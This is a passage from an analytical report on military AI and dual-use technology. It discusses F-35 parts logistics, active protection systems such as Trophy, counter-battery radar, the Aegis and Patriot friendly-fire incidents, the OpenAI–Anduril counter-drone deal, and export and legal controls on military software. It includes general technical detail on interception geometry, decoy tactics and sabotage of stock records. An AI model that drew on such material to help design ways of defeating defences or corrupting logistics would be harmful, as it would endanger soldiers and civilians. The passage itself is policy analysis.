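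To fill the gaps on the *Wasp*, the programme took 187 parts from the Marine Corps base at Iwakuni in Japan. The squadron there still had ten jets to keep flying, but during the *Wasp*'s deployment it had only about 46 per cent of the critical parts it needed in stock and waited an average of 12 days for the rest. A system that measures success by one unit's supplies can therefore leave another short of parts. Correcting the forecast may take minutes, but Bella says that suppliers take more than six months to deliver 70 per cent of the items that the Defense Logistics Agency stocks.

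Inaccurate or missing data has also sometimes led the F-35's logistics software to ground working aircraft, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020). In GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2020), users at all five sites the auditors visited said the electronic parts records were frequently wrong, corrupt or missing.

An enemy or a dishonest employee could cause such errors deliberately. Suppose the software orders more filters when the recorded stock falls below 20. A unit has five left, but somebody changes the record to 60. The software orders nothing, and the unit discovers the problem when the shelf is empty. The change is hard to notice if nobody knows the true number. In 2019 GAO found that the Pentagon did not have complete records of the F-35 parts it had bought, where they were and what they had cost. Breaking Defense later reported a GAO finding that one subcontractor had lost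 over a million spare parts, worth more than $85 million, between 2018 and 2022. Sabotage would be difficult to detect among losses on that scale, though neither finding is evidence of it. The basic defence is to count a random sample of shelves by hand and compare the results with the database.

Even accurate peacetime records can be misleading in war. In a war of attrition, Wood and colleagues note, an army may want only minimal repairs for vehicles it expects to lose soon, while a model trained in peacetime may keep recommending full maintenance. Fuel forecasts have the same weakness. A unit carrying ten days' fuel at the peacetime rate will run out in five if fighting doubles its consumption. If the next delivery takes seven days, the unit cannot move for two, perhaps under fire. Before relying on a forecast, a buyer should ask how long each unit could last if demand doubled and the next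 convoy did not arrive.

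## Armour, active protection and air defence

Body armour is about as purely protective as military equipment gets. The ceramic plate in a soldier's vest does nothing until something hits it, collects no information and cannot attack anyone. Active protection systems on tanks, counter-drone systems and missile defences protect people too, but they rely on radars, computers and projectiles that can also be used in an attack.

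### Body and vehicle armour

AI can help design body armour. Engineers test some samples, train a model to predict how a plate's ingredients and layers affect its weight and strength, and make only the new samples predicted to perform well. None of this requires pictures of people or places. The design model is easier to misuse than the plate. If it predicts which plates will stop a given bullet, an ammunition designer may be able to use it to search for bullets that penetrate a given plate. A company could reasonably sell the plates widely and keep the model to itself.

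Vehicle armour serves the same purpose but is very heavy. The Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (2016) explains that extra armour increases fuel use, wears out the suspension and can make a vehicle too heavy for some roads. The American Abrams and Israeli Merkava tanks weigh about 70 tons or more, according to Breaking Defense's *Trophy APS* (2018). Armies therefore want to stop a rocket before it reaches the armour.

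### How an active protection system stops a rocket

An active protection system is a missile defence for a single vehicle. The Israeli system Trophy, which the US Army also bought for its Abrams tanks, works in four steps.

1. Radars around the vehicle detect a fast object coming towards it. Some other systems use infrared or ultraviolet sensors.
2. A computer classifies the object by its speed and path, so that the system does not fire at birds or bullets.
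3. The computer predicts whether the object will hit.
4. If so, it calculates where to meet the object and fires. Trophy shoots a few small metal slugs at a point on the warhead, trying to disable it before it explodes.

The prediction uses simple geometry. Let **p** be the rocket's position relative to the centre of the vehicle and **v** its velocity. If the rocket flies straight, it will pass the centre at a distance of |**p** × **v**| / |**v**|. A rocket 50 metres away whose path points 10 degrees to one side will pass almost 9 metres from the centre and miss the tank, so the system does not fire.

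Active protection systems must fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot. A rocket flying at 200 metres per second from 100 metres away arrives in half a second, and people need about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light flashes, without judging anything. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away, while a reaction time of 0.5 milliseconds would cut that distance to 10 metres. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), identified 17 models that shoot down projectiles, all of which complete the whole process without human approval.

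People make their decisions before the system fires, when they switch it on, set its protection zones and tell infantry where to walk. These decisions matter because an interceptor can injure bystanders. Trophy's maker puts the risk to nearby people at under 1 per cent, but many other designs fire explosive rounds. A commander may have to switch the system off in a town full of civilians, which is also where an ambush is likely. SIPRI reports that when Trophy is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle, it shuts down if the link to the operator fails, whereas an attack drone with terminal guidance continues its attack.

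Enemies also develop weapons to defeat active protection. Russia's RPG-30 launcher fires a small decoy a fraction of a second before the real rocket, to draw the system's interceptor. Test results also vary between products. In 2019 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported that Trophy had countered most threats in basic range conditions. The rival Iron Fist performed inconsistently, largely because of dud interceptors and power failures.

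### Counter-drone systems and missile defence

A counter-drone system usually protects a base or a column of vehicles, and it has more time to respond. A drone detected 3 kilometres away and flying at 30 metres per second takes 100 seconds to arrive. An operator can assess one such drone in that time, but probably not 50 at once. The sensors can also serve more than one purpose. Some systems trace a drone's radio link back to its pilot, whom the defenders can then attack.

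Missile defence uses the same principles over a larger area. According to SIPRI, the Phalanx, a gun that protects American warships, selects a target by checking whether the object is approaching, whether it will hit the ship and how fast it is moving. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting. At least 89 countries had automatic air defences by 2017. In one mode, an operator must approve each launch. In the other, the system fires by itself, but an operator can abort. The Pentagon exempts some defences that use this second mode from senior review.

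The longer an air defence system's range, the less purely protective it is. Russia's S-400 can reportedly hit aircraft up to 250 kilometres away. If its owner places it near a border, it threatens a neighbour's aircraft over the neighbour's own territory.

### Tracing the shot back to the shooter

A radar that can predict where a rocket will land can also trace its path back to where it was fired. Published sources leave little doubt that Trophy does this and passes on the result. *Trophy Active Protection and Hostile Fire Detection System for Armored Vehicles* (2022), a datasheet from Leonardo DRS, the American partner of Trophy's Israeli maker, Rafael, lists the shooter's location among the information Trophy reports to the crew and to the battle management system, the network that shows a unit its own and enemy positions. By 2019, according to DOT&E, the US Army had connected Trophy to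 the tank's situational awareness system.

A Rafael executive told Breaking Defense that "active protection" was not an accurate term, because an enemy will keep shooting at someone who only protects himself. Trophy therefore radios the shooter's position to the other vehicles in the formation. *DRS and Rafael Propose New Tank Active Protection System to Army* (2014) quotes another company representative as saying that this allows "slew-to-cue", turning a sensor or gun straight to the reported position.

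None of these sources gives the accuracy of the estimate. An error of half a degree in the measured path would put the shooter about 3 metres from the true position at a range of 300 metres, but 26 metres away at 3 kilometres. Such an error could easily place the shooter in the flat next door. Intercepting the rocket raises no question about who lives there, but a crew that fires back must consider this and apply the rules of distinction and proportionality. Interception is a defensive use, but the reported position is put to a targeting use once someone aims at it.

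Counter-battery radar can serve both targeting and defence. DOT&E's *Q-53 Counterfire Target Acquisition Radar* (2013) says that American artillery units use the radar to locate enemy guns and shell them, while air-defence units use it to warn troops and intercept incoming rounds. The difference matters when the radar detects a false target. DOT&E's *AN/TPQ-53 (Q-53) Counterfire Radar Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2015) found that, in a mode for shorter ranges, the radar averaged 6.6 false targets per 12 hours of operation, against an Army limit of one, and that operators could not distinguish them from real ones. DOT&E warned that a false target could send soldiers to shelter needlessly when the radar is used for warning, or lead artillery to shell a place with no enemy in it when the radar is used for targeting. The Army planned to fix the software, so the rate today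 may be much lower.

A supplier that wants to build a purely defensive system could leave out the calculation that traces a rocket back to its launch point, since an interceptor does not need it. But the army would still have the radar track, and its engineers could probably add the calculation quickly. Crews also have a good reason to want it, because whoever fired the rocket may have another.

### ATLAS and the gunner

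The US Army's ATLAS project also put AI into combat vehicles, but to help crews shoot. Software searches infrared video for possible targets, highlights them on a screen and sends aiming data to the fire-control system. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that it would rank the targets and aim the gun, but would be physically unable to fire. The crew chooses the target and the ammunition. Thompson (2020), in *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, an Army video, says crews can complete three engagements in the time one normally takes. This is the Army's own claim, and it does not include the number of wrong targets.

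A reviewer who looked only for a human decision before each shot would overlook what a system is for. They would reject Trophy, which is mainly defensive but fires without human approval, and approve ATLAS, which is plainly a targeting use but cannot fire at all.

ATLAS protects the crew, because a tank that shoots first is more likely to survive, but that reasoning would make every weapon defensive. A more useful test is whether the system stops an attack that is already under way or helps to kill people who might attack later. Return fire guided by Trophy is a borderline case under this test when the shooter is reloading, but it is much more clearly a targeting use when another unit fires on the shooter's position an hour later.

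### Jervis on offence and defence

Political scientists have debated for decades whether anyone can sort weapons in this way. Robert Jervis, an American scholar of international relations, set out the classic argument in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, so they arm in turn. Jervis thought its severity depends on two variables.

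Jervis considers two variables, whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell defensive weapons and postures from offensive ones. One way to estimate the first is to ask how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar an opponent spends on forces that could attack. If it is less than a dollar, defence has the advantage. On the second, Jervis describes a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's territory.

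| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | The most dangerous case: states arm out of fear, and striking first pays | States alarm one another, but most can be safe without threatening their neighbours |
| Weapons can be told apart | A peaceful state can show its intentions, and an aggressor's purchases give some warning, but aggression may succeed | The safest case |

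If armour and interceptors were clearly defensive and cheap enough, helping to build them would make war less likely as well as less deadly. The usual criticism is that few weapons can be clearly classed as offensive or defensive. Jervis himself pointed out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel as it did in 1973 without air defences to cover its troops, even though anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they are used only once an enemy arrives.

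The Arms Control Association quotes a report on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which argued that Patriot, an American air and missile defence system, had to become more mobile because American forces were "now an offensive force". Forge maintains more generally that no weapon is inherently defensive.

Active protection defends vehicles, but it may also shift the advantage towards attack by giving them more freedom to advance. Infantry with anti-tank missiles are among the cheapest ways to stop an armoured invasion, and they depend on hiding. A system that destroys their missiles and reveals their position takes away much of that defence. If it also allows lighter armour, the force becomes easier to move. DOT&E listed "to control land areas including populations and resources" among the missions of Stryker vehicles with active protection.

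It is hard to measure how much more freely forces attack when they are protected. A government may invade for many reasons, and none of these sources shows that Trophy changed a decision to invade. The argument that protection encourages attack is stronger for systems that move with an army than for interceptors around a city, although those interceptors can also make a government less afraid of retaliation.

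### The lives that protection saves

The best reply is that some people will die without protection and nothing else can save them in time. Once a rocket is in the air, diplomacy and better target checks cannot help the crew it was fired at.

The usual evidence for active protection comes from Israel. The Congressional Research Service reports that anti-tank missiles hit about 50 Merkava tanks during the 2006 war in Lebanon and penetrated about 20, causing 23 crew casualties. In Gaza in 2014, after Israel had begun to install the Trophy active protection system, it had no confirmed tank losses to enemy fire. Seven soldiers died that summer when a rocket-propelled grenade hit an old M113 armoured personnel carrier.

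The comparison probably overstates Trophy's effect. Hezbollah and Hamas were different opponents, and in 2014 Israeli forces also used heavy firepower against missile teams, which may have saved crews but also killed civilians. Still, American testers fired at a Trophy-equipped tank 48 times without knocking it out. According to SIPRI, Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties in Gaza, though this covers only the interceptors and not the return fire.

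For an engineer, the reply is strongest when soldiers will go into danger anyway. The army sent the M113 into Gaza without Trophy, so withholding protection did not keep those seven soldiers at home. The reply is weaker if a government would call off an attack because it expected to lose too many of its own troops. In that case, the protection saves soldiers but may lead to the deaths of the people they attack.

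### When air defences shoot down the wrong aircraft

Protective systems have also killed people by mistake. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system in the world.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had collected accurate data, which showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian signal. But an operator had picked up a military signal, perhaps from a fighter on the ground at the same airport, and labelled the aircraft an F-14. The crew then interpreted later information to fit that label, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". One man repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending while his own screen showed it climbing.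 Just over seven minutes passed between detection and the decision to fire, and the captain had less than one minute to make the final decision.

Human error was central, but the computer system made it easier to make mistakes. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, explains that the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a distant American jet. When the captain asked about the old number, the crew correctly told him that the aircraft was descending, but they were describing the American jet. The large displays did not show whether a target was climbing, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended that the Navy look into adding this.

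A second ship, USS *Sides*, had less advanced equipment, but its captain correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian. He kept this to himself because he assumed Aegis had better information. *Vincennes* had also entered Iranian waters in pursuit of gunboats, so this defensive system was protecting a ship that had deliberately moved towards a fight.

In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot air defence system hit two friendly aircraft because its software misidentified them and people trusted it. The software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died in the two incidents. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described the operating procedure as largely automatic and said that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft also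 performed very poorly. According to FlightGlobal, the battery that hit the Tornado was working alone because vital communications equipment had not yet arrived.

A rare error can make up a large share of the shots. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. But it fired at only nine enemy missiles, so friendly aircraft accounted for two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, the rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. An automatic procedure suited to a mass missile attack was a poor fit for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more control by operators.

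Patriot's main job was to intercept missiles, and the board judged eight of its nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles killed anyone in the coalition forces. Switching the system off would have prevented the three deaths, but it would also have let those missiles land.

Recent friendly-fire incidents are less informative about automation than they first appear. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* recounts how, in December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook an American F/A-18 for a Houthi missile and shot it down. In March 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences. But the defence news site The War Zone relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter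 pilot had shot them down.

On 4 December 2026 another American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, after a series of drone and missile threats. Toropin (2026) adds in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the Pentagon will now call such events "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". The investigation continues. These cases show that misidentification remains common when friendly aircraft share the sky with drones and missiles, but none has yet been traced to an automated decision.

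### OpenAI, Anduril and "defensive only"

In December 2024, OpenAI agreed to work with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones. According to the announcement, quoted in Quartz, OpenAI's models would help "rapidly synthesize time-sensitive data", reduce the burden on operators and improve situational awareness. The companies planned to train the models on Anduril's data about drone threats. Until January 2024, OpenAI's rules had forbidden all military use.

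The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* reports that some employees objected and asked how OpenAI would keep the technology from being used against aircraft carrying people. Managers replied that the work concerned only defensive systems.

Limiting an air defence system to defensive use does not limit it to drones. Shooting down a bomber on its way to a base is defensive, and it kills the crew. A company that wants both limits has to specify both, and an engineer could then try to build them into the system.

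| Limit | What the software could enforce | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Only drones | Reject objects whose size, speed or signals suggest a crew | A large drone can resemble a light aircraft |
| Only incoming threats | Consider only objects that approach a protected place | The "place" may be a column that is invading another country |
| No return fire | Withhold the position of the drone's pilot | Another system may work it out from the same sensors |
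| No other products | Run the model only inside the counter-drone system | What engineers learn may help them elsewhere |

So a defensive function can be specified fairly well, at least for a fixed site, but the public announcement did not do this. The functions it described, summarising urgent data and improving situational awareness, would be just as useful to a crew choosing targets, and only the product's name made them defensive. Software settings also cannot determine what the protected troops do next.

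The last row of the table is a particular problem with Anduril as the partner, because the company also develops autonomous drones that can carry out lethal attacks. Records of which drones got past a defence are valuable for improving that defence, and equally valuable to someone designing a drone to get past the enemy's. OpenAI's work also extended beyond air defence when it later made a Pentagon agreement for use in classified settings. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* describes that agreement as limited to cloud networks. This limit restricts where the models run but does not require the work to be defensive.

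## How laws, export lists and aid programmes draw the lines

OpenAI and Anduril could announce defensive work without defining the term, but customs officers, military lawyers and aid officials need written rules to decide whether a particular piece of hardware or software may be exported or enter service. Most of these rules classify goods by criteria other than the harm they do.

### The Wassenaar lists

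The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on which arms and dual-use goods should need an export licence. Each government then decides whether to grant one. The group's *Munitions List* (2022) has 22 entries, and most of them cover goods "specially designed" or modified for military use. The entries group goods by type, so weapons often share an entry with equipment that protects people from them.

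| Entry | Weapons and targeting | Surveillance, protection and support |
|---|---|---|
| ML4 | Bombs, mines, missiles | Bomb-disposal equipment; missile protection for aircraft |
| ML5 | Bombing computers, weapon sights, target acquisition | Surveillance and warning equipment |
| ML6 | Tanks | Recovery vehicles, trailers |
| ML7 | Nerve agents such as sarin | Protective clothing, decontamination equipment |
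| ML13 | None | Armour plate, helmets, body armour |

ML5 matters most for AI. It includes "data fusion or sensor integration equipment", so a system that combines radar and video to warn a base of an attack falls under the same entry as a bombing computer. The list does not distinguish between the two, though a licensing officer may well do so. Software has its own entry, ML21, which covers programs specially designed or modified to operate or maintain listed equipment. A fault-prediction program written for a particular tank's gearbox therefore counts as military goods, even though its use is logistical.

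The term "specially designed" fits general-purpose software poorly. The port's lorry counter was designed for a port, so the munitions list does not cover it, even if a ministry's engineers could retrain it for military use in a week. The list probably would cover the retrained version, but by then the army would already have it. The test for direct participation in hostilities is at least based on what a person does, whereas an export list has to classify an object before anyone uses it.

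One exemption from ML4 comes close to separating a protective use by technical means. It covers systems that airliners can carry to decoy anti-aircraft missiles. Such a system is exempt if, among other conditions, it works only in the aircraft that carries it, its software resists unauthorised access, and it disables itself when removed. A supplier could try something similar with an AI model that runs only on a particular machine, but the lock would have to be stronger because a thief can copy a model without removing anything.

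The separate dual-use list covers civilian goods that exceed technical thresholds, such as the sensitivity of a camera or the speed of a chip. Thresholds suit hardware, but they do little to distinguish a model that labels lorries from one that labels tanks. The list also exempts most software that anyone can freely obtain, so it would not have stopped ArduPilot from reaching either side in Ukraine.

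### The EU's rule for surveillance exports

Regulation 2021/821 makes dual-use controls binding across the European Union. It covers goods, software and technology, and applies to brokering, transit and technical assistance as well as exports, as the lawyer Pitet explains. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) combines the Wassenaar list with similar groups' lists covering missile, nuclear, chemical and biological technology.

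Updating the EU's control list takes time. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the changes of November 2025 drew on a Wassenaar list dated 5 December 2024, more than 11 months earlier. Wassenaar members, including Russia, also decide by consensus. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the 2025 update was the first to include emerging technologies on which the international groups had not agreed.

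Article 5 of the regulation differs from the lists because it depends on what the customer might do with the item. It covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", meaning dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities warn that the items may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the law of war. If an exporter's own checks show that the items are intended for such a use, the exporter must tell the authorities.

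This rule clearly covers spyware for a police force that jails dissidents, but it fits other surveillance less well. The police in Xinjiang collected much of their data openly, by visiting people's homes, and an app for recording those visits may not count as covert. Ordinary cloud storage is not specially designed for surveillance, even when it holds millions of intercepted calls. The rule therefore considers harm only for a narrow class of products.

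### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. One reason given in its preamble is that international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force, but the exclusion extends well beyond lethal force. For example, software that assigns tasks to warehouse staff according to their personal traits is high-risk under the Act and has to meet extra requirements, but the Act does not apply if an army uses the same software only for soldiers in its depots.

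The word "exclusively" limits the gap, because a product for both soldiers and police has to comply, and a military system comes under the Act if the police later borrow it. The Act thus covers military systems repurposed for civilian use, while export controls mainly concern the reverse.

The limits of "military" are harder to define because states use the term differently, as Persi Paoli and colleagues note. Suppose a face-matching camera at a border crossing stores travellers' faces in a database. The Act applies if the police run the camera, but if soldiers run it, their government may argue that the purpose is national security.

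### Whether Article 36 covers decision-support software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, is the closest international rule to a check before use. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can also set conditions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) suggests restricting an unpredictable AI system to defence, stable surroundings or direct human control.

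An autonomous weapon clearly needs a review, but the need is disputed for software that recommends a target and leaves the attack to people. Whether such software needs a review depends on how the word "means" is defined. Justin McClelland, who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces, proposed in 2003 that it includes non-weapon equipment that has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". Buchan concludes that Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems meet this definition, even though people make the final decision, but that software for mapping terrain or navigating a ship does not.

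Governments have not settled what counts as a means, apart from weapons. The Netherlands and Switzerland said in 2017 that this was "up for debate". The United States, which has not joined the treaty, carries out reviews as a matter of policy, but only of weapons and weapon systems. Buchan explains that a sensor counts as part of a weapon system if it is integral to the weapon, as in a guided missile. A program that suggests targets for whichever aircraft is free is much harder to treat as part of any one weapon.

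Klonowska (2022) makes the case for a wide reading, because a force may be unable to achieve the same result without the software. She proposes four criteria:

- The software, or its expected use, could break international law.
- It is an integral part of military decisions, such as the choice of targets.
- It interprets, translates or filters information instead of merely displaying it.
- The army intends to use it in the conduct of hostilities.

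Software that matches faces in a drone's video against a list of suspects meets all four criteria, but a plain video feed from the drone does not meet the third.

A wide reading could cover too much, because almost everything an army owns affects its offensive capability. Maintenance software that returned hundreds of jets to service would affect it more than many weapons do. Klonowska's last criterion probably excludes most such software, but someone has to judge what counts as the conduct of hostilities. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja favour checking whether international law regulates each function of a system, rather than having an overly legalistic argument about the treaty's terms. This seems the most practical approach for a product with many functions, since lawyers could examine the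 part that ranks targets and spend little time on the part that orders tyres.

Lawyers also disagree about when an update requires a new review. Buchan would require one only for a material change, such as turning a program that guards a network into one that attacks the intruder's computers. Making a drone lighter would not count. Australia plans to keep reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their service. On either view, replacing the language model in a targeting product should probably trigger a review, because the models in Drinkall's simulations differed so much in how they treated civilians. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on reviews of cyber weapons, because their code also keeps changing.

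Compliance is a bigger problem than wording. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the rule, pointed out that states need not publish their reviews and that no international body checks them.

Even a thorough review might not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. Lawyers who examine a targeting system before it enters service do not check every building in its database. They could have required a recent picture of the target before each attack, but that would have helped only if commanders followed the requirement.

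### Japan's five categories

Japan's early restrictions on arms exports grew into a near-total ban, which the government eased in 2014, according to Army Recognition. Under the later rules, Japan could export most finished equipment only for milder uses: rescue, transport, warning, surveillance or minesweeping.

These five categories excluded fighter jets and missiles, but they did not separate defence from attack. A transport aircraft can carry paratroopers, and the air surveillance radars that the Japanese company Mitsubishi Electric sold to the Philippines can warn a city or direct a fighter towards its target. The categories also left out body armour, one of the most purely protective products. Michigan Public's *Japan approves scrapping a ban on lethal weapons exports* (2026) mentions flak jackets among the goods that Japan sent to Ukraine, and the government had to change its guidelines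 in March 2022 to send them.

On 21 April 2026 Japan's cabinet abolished the categories. The government's *Review of the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2026) divides finished equipment by whether it can kill or wound people or destroy objects.

| | "Arms" | "Non-arms" |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive them | 17 countries that have signed a transfer agreement | Any country |
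| A country where fighting is under way | Not normally, but exceptions are possible | Allowed |
| Who examines the sale | Four ministers | Usually officials |

Officials still examine each proposed sale to "any country", so approval is not automatic. One of the first deals under the new rules could supply the Philippines with used warships, according to RTHK (2026).

The new test is simpler than the old one, and it works well for a rifle or a tent. Targeting software is harder to classify because it destroys nothing by itself. If officials classed it as "non-arms", Japan could send it to a country at war that could not normally receive a rifle. The rules also do not class parts as arms or non-arms, and they place no general limit on who may receive parts. A missile's guidance computer could therefore go through a lighter procedure than the complete missile.

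The government made the change to strengthen allies and keep enough factories running to sustain a long war. It did not justify the change by arguing that the categories were incoherent. The previous governing coalition had discussed the limit without reaching a conclusion, and the parties that formed the new coalition agreed in October 2025 to end it. A company that relied on the five categories as its own ethical standard would have lost it for reasons unrelated to its products.

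### "Non-lethal" aid and the modified radars

Before 2022, some of Ukraine's supporters gave only "non-lethal" aid for long periods. The United States did so until it approved Javelin anti-tank missiles in December 2017. Non-lethal aid can include goods that help someone else to kill, because the label excludes only goods that kill by themselves.

Counter-battery radar is the clearest example. By February 2015 the US Army had delivered smaller radars to Ukraine that trace mortar rounds back to where they were fired, "enabling quick countermeasures" (Ricchiazzi, 2015, *Radar mission to Ukraine proves challenging, successful*). That November it delivered two larger AN/TPQ-36 radars. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, describes the AN/TPQ-36s as non-lethal assistance and gives their effective range against artillery as about 18 kilometres.

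The American paperwork was less clear. The U.S. Army's *US delivers two Q-36 Counter Battery Radar Systems to Ukraine* reports that President Obama made two sums available for the delivery. The larger, of at most $20 million, was for defence goods and services, and the smaller, of at most $1.5 million, was for non-lethal ones. The radars reportedly cost $10 million each, so the $20 million probably paid for them, and officials may not have classed them as non-lethal.

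The United States also reportedly modified the radars so that they could not cover Russian territory. The Atlantic Council's *US to Ship Modified Radar Systems to Ukraine*, which relays American press reporting, attributes this to officials. According to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, the officials did not want Ukrainian forces to use the radars to fire back at guns in Russia and escalate the war. Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, criticised the change.

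Halving the radar's range from 18 to 9 kilometres would stop it from reaching into Russia from 10 kilometres inside Ukraine. But it would also cut the area covered to a quarter, so the radar would miss many of the separatists' guns inside Ukraine. The crew could also drive it to 5 kilometres from the border, where it would again reach 4 kilometres into Russia. A limit based on the map would avoid both problems, but only if the radar could determine its own position and nobody could change the settings.

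Whatever the method, the modification did not separate defence from targeting. Ukrainian gunners could still use the radars to shell separatists, but soldiers and civilians lost the warning the radars might have given of shells from Russia. The limit was a reasonable way to reduce the risk of escalation, but it removed a protective use along with a targeting one.

The label "non-lethal" remains popular. The Kingdom of Morocco's *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a contribution to international discussions of military AI, groups intelligence, logistics and decision support as "non-lethal military capabilities". Its examples include choosing safe routes for convoys and identifying vehicles and troop movements from the air. The second of these can easily be the first step in a strike.

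### Why some technologies resist agreements

An aid programme or export list needs only one government to check its own goods, but a treaty between rivals also needs a way to detect cheating. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argue that two features of a technology determine how hard cheating is to detect.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how developers make it, where its owners keep it, and how fast they could convert it. If the versions look alike, inspectors have to examine them more closely. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is widely used, inspectors who examine it closely also learn secrets about many other things.

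| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and recent drones: no agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". A technology can move from one combination to another, as rockets did. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed limits.

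A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration reported that inspections could disclose too much about other American space systems. Nuclear inspections are more acceptable because an inspector at a reactor learns little about tanks or aircraft.

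The evidence covers 24 weapon technologies in 29 periods. Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of the 29 periods as strong support for the theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. That is an impressive record, but they classified both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. Only five cases are in the dead zone, and one of those is motor vehicles, which may lack a treaty simply because nobody wanted one.

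### Testing the theory on AI software

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". They are extrapolating, because their data leave out components and technologies used only for support or logistics.

Under a treaty that allowed AI for military supply but banned it for choosing targets, a general image model would do badly on every part of distinguishability. Developers build the supply and targeting versions in much the same way until the last stage of training. The two files look alike and can run on the same computers, and converting one into the other may take a week. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to see the labels, the training pictures and the connections to other systems. Even if they found no violation, the army could load a different model after they left. Integration is also high, since one language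 model may summarise repair reports, personnel files and intercepted calls.

Vaynman and Volpe worry mostly about what inspectors learn about *other* equipment. AI adds another risk, because knowing how a targeting or missile-defence model works makes the model easier to fool. An army would have good reason to hide the software of an active protection system even if that software had no other use.

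The verdict is too sweeping for narrow systems. A model that recognises only cracks in propeller blades has few uses, and its labels and training images make its purpose fairly clear. Nobody gains much by deceiving it. It would be relatively easy to inspect, but there is also little reason for a treaty to cover it.

The theory also does not rule out controls that avoid inspection by a rival. In 2013 the Wassenaar states added software for breaking into phones and computers to their dual-use list, even though cyber weapons are in the dead zone. This was possible because each government examines its own exporters. A licensing officer can demand a model's training data without exposing it to an enemy. But nobody outside checks what that government's own forces do with the software.

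For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of possession. Other states could then watch for forbidden effects without needing to inspect the software, but they could respond only after the harm was done. This approach suits a rule against attacking schools, since outsiders could establish within weeks that missiles had hit the school in Minab. It works much less well for a rule against letting AI choose targets, because officials and investigators still disagree, nine months after the strike, about what part the Maven software played in it.

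## Writing limits into contracts and checking that they hold

Rival states can rarely inspect each other's software, but a supplier often knows more about its customer. It agrees the terms of sale, may run the servers, and sometimes has engineers working beside the users. It can write a use restriction into the contract, but the restriction achieves little unless somebody would notice a breach and could act on it.

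### Four choices for a supplier

| Choice | A clause of this kind | A use that nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all military work | OpenAI's former ban on "military and warfare" | Forbidden |
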